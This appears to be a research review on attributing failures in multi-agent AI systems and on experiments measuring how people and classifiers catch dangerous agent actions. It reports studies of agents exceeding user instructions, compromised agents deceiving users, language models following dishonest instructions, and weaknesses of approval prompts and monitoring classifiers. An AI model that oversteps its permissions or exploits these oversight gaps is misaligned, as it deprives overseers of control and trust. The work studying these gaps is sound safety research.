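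Much of the improvement since 2025 may come from the choice of model and the form of the question. On the automatic logs, Liao and colleagues report 15.9% step accuracy for the original method that reads the whole log at once. Guo and colleagues got 50.0% from a version of that method using Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. Their own method scored only four percentage points higher.

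Failures in longer runs remain difficult to trace. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel planning and other tasks, with an average of 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of six methods found the step with the decisive error in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always naming the most common role for each type of task. Stronger models helped only a little. On a sample of 200 runs, the same method found the step in 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

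As of late 2026, the best methods find the decisive step in about half of the short logs and at most about a third of the long ones.

### Errors that researchers plant

Accuracy can look much higher when researchers create the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, created its failures by replaying successful runs up to a certain point and then inserting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark kept only the runs that failed because of the inserted error, so the responsible step was known.

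Guo and colleagues found the decisive step in 80.9% of the benchmark's Magentic-One runs, which have planted errors, compared with 31.0% of the natural failures in the hand-designed Who&When logs. Length explains some of the difference, because the runs with planted errors are short, but the method still found the step in 56.1% of those with more than seven agent steps. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves, so scores on them are a poor guide to how well a firm could trace its own failures.

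The logs can also reveal the correct answer. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, one event differed from the orchestrator's progress record, and that event was the planted error. A method with access to that record could have scored well without diagnosing anything. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing.

### Longer runs and larger teams

Failures are generally harder to trace in longer logs, though accuracy does not fall steadily with length. In *LongRCA Bench*, all six methods did worse on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group, but the best method scored 18.6% on the second-longest group and 23.6% on the longest. The groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so length may not explain all these differences. Liao and colleagues divided the hand-designed Who&When logs into six groups by length and found that their method's step accuracy did not fall much on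 longer logs, but each group contains only about ten logs.

The position of an error in a run can also affect how often it is traced correctly. In Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early errors in that system often concern planning and may not show until later work fails. In the two other systems they tested, accuracy was about the same throughout the run.

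Researchers have hardly measured how the number of agents affects failure tracing. *POIROT* (2026) used 121 of the automatic Who&When logs, of which 23 involved two agents, 89 involved three and 9 involved four. This range is too narrow to show what happens as a team grows.

Chen and colleagues provide a rough comparison between one agent and several. Their 220 failures include 44 from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules they treated as separate components. The same method found the decisive step in 29.6% of these failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. The tasks differed, but these results don't suggest that a single agent's failures are easier to trace than a team's.

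### Gaps in the record

Of the three ways in which causal attribution can fail, better logging can fully cure only one: gaps in the record.

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from these logs. In the refund example, such a log would include the intake agent's note but not the order record it used, so an investigator could not tell whether the agent left out the $90 price or never received it.

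Chen and colleagues filled this gap by placing a program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response, which required no changes to the agents. With full traces, accuracy rose from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step. The agents' inputs contributed most. When the researchers removed only the inputs and kept the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 19%.

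A text log can still be incomplete if agents also work with images. *Fine-MFA* (2026) examined 270 failures of agents that operated computer screens or acted in simulated physical spaces. Text was enough to trace 125 of them, but tracing the other 145 also required the images the agents had seen.

### A complete record that is hard to interpret

The methods Chen and colleagues tested missed the decisive step about 70% of the time, even with full traces and the correct answer to the task. The researchers then let the investigating agent rerun the system from suspected steps to test what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently, but step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

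Reducing the remaining errors calls for better analysis. In *LongRCA Bench*, the investigating model sometimes chose the wrong step even when the decisive one was in the excerpts it was given. Guo and colleagues scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher when they checked how agents used information than when they only mapped which steps depended on which. More logging can help indirectly if it makes reruns possible or records handoffs in a form that is easy to check. For example, an empty field for the returned item's price would have pointed an investigator to the intake agent's note.

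### Failures with no single decisive step

In other cases, no single correction would have been enough. Suppose the retailer's policy agent always tells the payment agent to refund the full order value. If only the intake agent changes, adding the kettle's price to its note, the payment agent still refunds $900. If only the policy agent changes, asking for a refund of the item's price, the note still contains only the $900 figure. The refund is correct only if both agents change, so no single step satisfies the formula, even if the log is complete.

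For such cases, *DCFA* selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. One of its examples is a puzzle about the programming language Unlambda. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and a third agent made up an answer from them. Correcting either of the first two steps would have only partly solved the problem, so the method selects the third. This is a reasonable way to decide what to repair first, but it does not make the third agent the sole cause.

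*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead looks for a set of steps, on the grounds that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors. An investigator given a set knows more about what happened, but still has to decide how much each step mattered.

### Disagreement among experts

The benchmarks mostly score methods against human judgement, and people often disagree about which step was decisive. When two annotators labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. They agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of cases. Two experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels may be better than these figures suggest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes coding runs in which three annotators each chose a different step.

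Other studies of coding agents found more agreement, perhaps because a failing test gives annotators the same starting point. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) worked backwards from the failing test with a reference solution and reached a kappa of 0.73. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.94 across its labels, but its annotators reviewed drafts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have steered them towards the same answers.

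People seem to agree more readily on whether a step is wrong than on which wrong step mattered. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a dataset of 8,509 steps in which annotators agreed 89.1% of the time on whether a step was correct, neutral or incorrect.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that low scores come largely from benchmarks that accept only one answer. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

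The researchers then sampled several answers from each model and compared the resulting ranking with the number of experts who had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed systems and 0.79 on automatic ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Single-answer scores therefore understate how useful models are for producing a shortlist of suspect steps.

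However, disagreement over labels cannot explain all the low scores. The location of a planted error is known, yet the best method Guo and colleagues tested missed it in 43% of the runs from DyLAN, a system in which agents debate.

Agreement between readers does not prove that they found the cause, either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares readers' judgements with measurements of how an agent's chance of success changed during a run. A person with a software-engineering background read 30 failed runs and marked a mistake in 23 of them. Only two of the marks fell within the interval in which the run was lost, and ten came after the run was already lost. Claude Opus 5.5 placed only one of its 19 marks in that interval, yet it gave the same answer as the person for 15 of the 30 runs. The evidence is limited because there was only one human reader, but it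 suggests that a plausible reading of a log can be wrong about what caused the failure.

Reruns provide a stronger test. The annotators for *TrajAudit* corrected the step they had marked and let the agent continue. A successful rerun is evidence that the step contributed to the failure, but correcting a different step might also have worked.

### Debugging and blame

An imperfect guess about which step to change can be good enough for an engineer debugging a failed task, because a wrong guess only wastes some time. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that feeding its attributions back to existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. Someone who may have to pay for harm, or lose a job over it, can reasonably demand better evidence than the output of a method that finds the right step a third of the time. *DCFA* presents its method as a diagnostic aid and warns against using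 it to assign responsibility without human oversight.

Blame may also belong somewhere other than the decisive step. Attribution methods can only choose among the steps in the trace, which doesn't include the retailer's decision to remove the clerk from the process or the decision to use a handoff form without a field for the item's price. Changing either decision could have prevented the loss. Courts also apply their own tests of causation, which don't necessarily identify the earliest correctable step as the cause.

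The benchmarks also begin with runs already known to have failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently, without the error message that ordinary software might produce. An agent can also complete its task while taking an action the user had reserved for themselves, and a benchmark of failed tasks would leave out such cases.

Tracing a failure precisely matters less for accountability if one person is responsible for all refunds. If a different team is responsible for each agent, the retailer has to identify the right agent, and even the best methods get this wrong in roughly a quarter to a half of natural failures. Poor causal attribution therefore harms accountability most where nobody has agreed beforehand who will answer for a failure, which supports the rival view's emphasis on assigned ownership.

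### Records that people can read and trust

Agents are in some ways easier to investigate than people. Chen and colleagues recorded what each agent received and could rerun the system, whereas an office rarely records everything a clerk read before she approved a refund, and nobody can repeat her decision with one sentence changed. Splitting work among agents may even make it easier to trace, because the log records conclusions that a single worker would have kept in her head.

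Automated analysis is also cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 in model fees for all 1,228 runs. The experts recruited by In and colleagues each needed about 31 minutes to analyze a log from a hand-designed system.

But a record is useful only if somebody can read it. At 31 minutes per log, a firm whose agents failed 1,000 times a day would need more than 500 hours of expert time daily to review every failure. If it left most of them to software, it would depend on methods that often identify the wrong step as the source of the failure. Reid and colleagues also warn that communication between agents may drift beyond what people can understand.

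The record must also be faithful. A log shows what an agent wrote, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its action. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the visible reasoning of leading models is becoming less informative.

Messages and tool calls are less vulnerable to this problem. The retailer can establish that the intake agent's note omitted the price and that the payment agent then sent $900, whatever either agent wrote about its reasons. To test the note's effect without relying on the agent's explanation, the retailer can add the $90 price to the note, run the payment agent twenty times and count how often it pays the right amount. The test requires the same version of the model and a copy of the payment system that moves no real money. If the error began with the supplier's agent, the retailer also needs the supplier's cooperation.

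## Experiments with people who approve, review and delegate

In the refund example, the clerk protects the retailer only if she notices that $900 is the wrong amount. Experimenters can measure how often people in her position notice such errors by planting bad requests or faulty work and counting how many get past them. Some experiments test approvals, which can still stop an action, and others test checks made after the action. A refusal must also change what the software does. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a gate, which stops the action when the reviewer refuses, from an advisory review, which may record the refusal while the action goes ahead.

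### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which measured whether 1,053 paid testers would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

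The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). A classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

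Using both checks would have stopped few more commands than the classifier alone. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

The testers had no stake because their own files were never at risk. A programmer protecting her own work might read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

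Each person also saw only one planted command, so the figures for early and late prompts compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment cannot show whether one person in seven always checks or everybody checks one time in seven. A firm would choose its reviewers better in the first case and change their working conditions in the second.

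Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default. It does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which may be the easiest for software to recognise. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the classifier missed more than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's experiment is therefore good evidence that people often approve clearly dangerous commands in a stream of routine prompts, but weaker evidence about how much better than people the classifier would do on a firm's real work.

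### Other experiments on approval

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the last request seems harmless by itself.

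People who saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, approved 55% of the forbidden requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43%. A third also saw the user's original instructions and a full log, and approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, reorganised around a sentence that stated the consequence, and approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals in the fourth group to 4 more.

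People took longer to decide with the consequence statement than with the conventional prompt (a median of 33 seconds against 16) and refused more legitimate requests (14% against 8%). Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are forbidden. At these rates, reviewers using the conventional prompt would take about four and a half hours and stop four or five of the ten, along with 82 legitimate requests. With the consequence statement, they would take over nine hours and stop seven or eight, along with 140 legitimate requests. Reviewers may catch fewer forbidden requests than this if they become less alert when only one request in a hundred is bad.

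Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 60% of the overreach. Some of what they let through looked helpful, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

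Noticing that an agent itself has gone wrong seems harder. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more easily deceived than other participants. This result concerns awareness during the work, so it is not directly comparable with refusals at a prompt.

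*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) finds that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and several said their focus had narrowed.

### Checking finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied checks made after an agent has done its work. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and they could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent. Of the 71 such defects with a usable result, they fixed 28, or 39%.

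In 65 of the 71 failures, the programmer did more than the compulsory check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. For example, one task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five of the 35 cases, the programmer had the revealing result on the screen but misread it.

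Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. Those who missed one rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better indicator. Programmers averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it.

Redesigning a display can make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a twelve-person study comparing an old and a new display of the record people use to check a web agent's answers. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They tended to find errors faster with the new display, but when they missed an error, their average confidence in the wrong answer was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with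 3.6 with the old one.

Help from another AI may also direct reviewers' attention to the wrong problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without examining it enough.

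### Why the detection rates differ

| Experiment | Type of check | Share of items that were bad | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Approval | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | Approval | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, every action approved individually | Approval | 7 of 18 | 60% |
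| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | After the fact | 2 of 6 | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | After the fact | Half | 54% |

In the table, neither approval nor checking afterwards appears to work better than the other. The clearest pattern is that people caught the smallest share of bad items where those items were rarest. Rarity may not be the cause, because the experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and difficulty of errors. Still, Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when violations are rare, and the programming experiment partly supports this. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people.

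If people do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, more reliable agents will make their supervisors less effective. The firm may still end up with fewer uncaught errors. For example, if errors fall from 100 to 10 per month and detection falls from 60% to 15%, uncaught errors drop from 40 to an average of 8.5 per month.

None of these experiments varied the number of agents, so they support the claim about growth only where new agents or tools bring more prompts, longer records or rarer errors, as in the model that compares the rate of decisions with the rate of proper review. Approval can also stop an action before it takes effect, such as a payment before it leaves the bank, and detection rates do not measure this advantage.

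### Delegation and dishonesty

The person giving the agent its task can also be the source of the problem. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants were paid more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

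Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces. Some wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report for each roll, and about 75% of them stayed honest. Others chose example data for the machine to learn from, which led to more cheating. The rest set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them chose full honesty.

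Each of these set-ups involved one person and one handoff to a machine, yet honesty varied widely with the interface, which supports the rival view about design. The results also show how a vague instruction can weaken accountability. If the retailer's head of refunds tells an agent to keep payouts low and the agent starts refusing valid claims, the record contains no order to refuse them.

The researchers also had people give instructions in ordinary language to either human agents or language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people did not consistently ask them for more cheating. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and they worked best when the task instructions named the forbidden behaviour. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often.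 A person who refuses to cheat is an informal check on the boss, and a firm loses that check when it replaces that person with an agent that complies.

### Who gets the blame

Adding parties could spread blame more thinly or concentrate it on whoever was closest to the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested this by adding a developer to stories about a user and an AI system. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user's responsibility, clearly when the AI had a medium degree of agency and less clearly when it had little. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

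In that experiment, people did not focus their blame on the nearest person. However, the developer in the stories was an obvious one to blame, having either ignored safety evaluations for profit or failed to run them. The result might differ if the additional party were a supplier that had done nothing obviously wrong.

People also distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. In another, based on publicised AI failures, a moral violation led people to judge the AI's conduct more harshly, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it, although the AI itself cannot compensate anyone.

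In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, mock jurors divide fault first with the AI on the list of possible recipients, and then without it. The comparison tests where the AI's share goes when the AI is removed. If most of it went to the operator, that would fit the "moral crumple zone", the idea that the nearest human absorbs too much of the responsibility.

These experiments vary the people around an AI system and the options for blaming it, but not the number of agents. The evidence that each party receives less blame as parties are added therefore applies to people, and extending it to teams of agents is a guess.

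### Fewer prompts and sorting by risk

If fatigue is the problem, one remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited, so that extra prompts can make outcomes worse. It also considers an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests. It proposes that the software adjust how readily it asks for approval based on the reviewer's current load. These results come from a model, not an experiment on people.

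Experiments with people suggest that showing them fewer approval prompts is not enough to make them catch the actions they should block. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions for a second group, which cut their prompts from 18 to 10. This group blocked 54% of the overreach, no better than the 60% blocked by people who saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help over a full working day.

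Sorting actions by risk reduces the load more selectively. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and preferring drafts and other reversible steps where the task permits. The retailer might have the clerk approve every change of bank details and check a sample of small refunds afterwards.

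The sorting can fail when each step looks minor, as with the five refunds of $180 for one order. It also does little to improve each decision. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

Letting users write the sorting rules produced worse results. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreach, and overall the group blocked only 40% of it. Some people joined this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The cause remains unclear,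 because the prompts participants saw depended on the rules they had chosen.

### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Reviewing a plan means making one larger decision instead of many small ones. People seem to engage more with plans, since users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so these figures do not measure how well people spot danger.

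*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and card payments. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, take part in carrying it out, or both. Their involvement helped repair poor plans and errors in execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the result. Plausible plans misled them into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took more mental effort, and in some tasks people made the plan worse.

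Approving a plan can also lead people to check the resulting work less. In interviews described in *Waypoint* (2026), experienced developers sometimes treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and reviewed less code because they assumed the agent had followed it. Reviewing a plan also cannot catch problems that arise later. The agent with the auditor's file could have presented an acceptable plan and then copied the raw invoices after reading a malicious note. Plan review is therefore better suited to catching a misunderstood request than a departure from the approved plan.

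### Testing the reviewers

A firm can use the researchers' method to test its own reviewers, mixing known bad requests in with real ones and counting how many the reviewers refuse. The test is safe if it changes only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment. To test checks made after the fact, the firm can plant a defect in a copy of the work and remove the defect before release.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) included unnecessary data in 5 of 20 permission questions and told participants to be careful because this could happen. A test with such a warning measures whether people can recognise a bad request. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers will notice one in their everyday work will get a closer measure without the warning.

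Small tests measure a reviewer's catch rate imprecisely. A reviewer who catches 3 of 20 planted requests has a measured rate of 15%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. A firm can therefore judge a team or a type of prompt sooner than it can fairly judge one employee. The planted requests also need to vary, because a clerk who has learned to spot a $900 refund for a kettle may still miss a changed bank account.

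Testing may improve people's performance as well as measure it. Between the two rounds of the programming experiment, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, and their checks became better targeted. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Automated approval

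Anthropic's auto mode sends each of an agent's tool calls through a classifier, which is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

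Research outside the company also supports automated blocking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the pending action with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions (89%). Letting the monitor block actions reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. When records were incomplete, the monitor blocked much more legitimate work, and completion fell to 77%.

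Much of the benefit disappears if the software only asks people to approve an action. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions and referred them to people, who approved them 46% of the time. Auto mode has the same weakness whenever the agent responds to a block by asking the user for permission.

Critics object that automated approval moves control to whoever builds the classifier. Yan points out that the classifier makes every decision that users have not specified themselves. The company that builds it defines what counts as destructive and can quickly change that definition for every customer. A blind spot in a shared classifier affects every firm that uses it, whereas a human reviewer's blind spot affects only their own firm. It is also less clear who is responsible for an action, because the user never saw it and the vendor never knew what the task was for.

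Defenders of auto mode can reply that customers keep a good deal of control. In Claude Code, customers' own permission rules apply before the classifier, they can add to the actions it must never approve, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Defenders can also argue that manual approval gives users little real control if they approve nearly everything.

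The reply is convincing about prohibitions and less so about permissions. Auto mode sets aside a user's "allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code. This is probably sensible, but it lets the vendor decide which of the customer's choices take effect. A firm can recover some control by naming an owner for the rules, testing each new version of the classifier with its own planted requests, and agreeing with the vendor in advance who pays when the classifier lets a harmful action through.

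## Records of use and surveys of organisations

Researchers can use logs of real use to measure how long people let agents run, what they approve and how often they step in. They cannot use them to measure what share of bad requests people catch, because nobody has a list of which requests should have been refused, as an experimenter who plants dangerous commands does. The largest logs belong to the companies that sell the agents, and those companies decide what to publish.

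### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including use of Claude Code. It measures the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

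Newer data show a slightly longer tail, with a 99.9th percentile of almost an hour. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions up to September 2026 from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. These developers are early adopters and use several companies' agents, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Based on a model's classification of the decisions, users made about 70% of those on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

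People are also giving agents larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. OpenAI employs or pays several of these researchers. They found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. In May, more than 70% of users requested a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

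### Approving less and interrupting more

People approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

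Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the rise in automatic approval is poor evidence that people are losing control.

The interruption data only partly support this reading. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the other common reasons was to stop a harmful action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input regardless of how closely the agent is monitored.

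The rate per turn can also mislead, because turns contain different numbers of actions, so a user can interrupt more turns but a smaller share of the agent's actions. In Anthropic's later data, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. If new users resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, new users interrupted about 1 in every 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75. This comparison is rough, because one study grouped people by time on the product and the other by their grasp of the task.

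By contrast, users in the study by Baumann and colleagues interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in their next message. They mostly supervised by checking what the agent had done and asking for changes. This suits code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be too late for the retailer's refund, since the $900 would have been paid before anyone objected.

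Users often corrected the agent, but its code was still not safe. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in code from these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users evidently missed many of these flaws.

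Counts of interventions are also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among customers as good signs. Both may be, but a count of interventions is weak evidence of control unless the number needed is also known.

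### Approvals and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic suspects that much of this approval is rubber-stamping. However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If ten prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a careful user who refuses exactly those ten approves 99%, and a careless user who refuses 30 at random approves 97%. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence of inattention.

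The approval rate also leaves out every action for which no prompt appears. Users can write rules that allow a type of command without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share that allows any shell command at 5%. Another 43% have rules that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python. These rules are nearly as permissive, because the agent can write a program that does whatever a shell command could.

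Other users skip the checks. In 62% of cases, users had at some point either turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

These habits create implicit delegated authority even with only one agent. A programmer who allows Python so that the agent can run a test has also allowed any Python the agent writes next month. The programmer gave the permission explicitly but did not consider the later actions.

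Anthropic has begun to make automated approval the default, so a further rise in automatic approval after August 2026 will partly reflect that change rather than growing trust among users.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual and automated approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a company's live database counts as a 7, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval.

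Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the flagging itself could produce such a gap. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all 63 in both. If they also flag 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,562 harmless sessions under automated approval, perhaps because long unattended runs look more suspicious, the rate is 2.4%. Automated approval would then look less than half as dangerous, although serious harm was equally common in both modes. A different pattern of flagging could instead hide a larger advantage for automated approval.

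Users also chose their own mode. Programmers who work on live databases may tend to keep manual approval, and their sessions would do more damage under either mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it does not depend on the cut-off of 7, but the groups may still have differed in their users and tasks. The comparison agrees with the experiment on testers, but would be weak evidence without it.

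### How common multi-agent systems are

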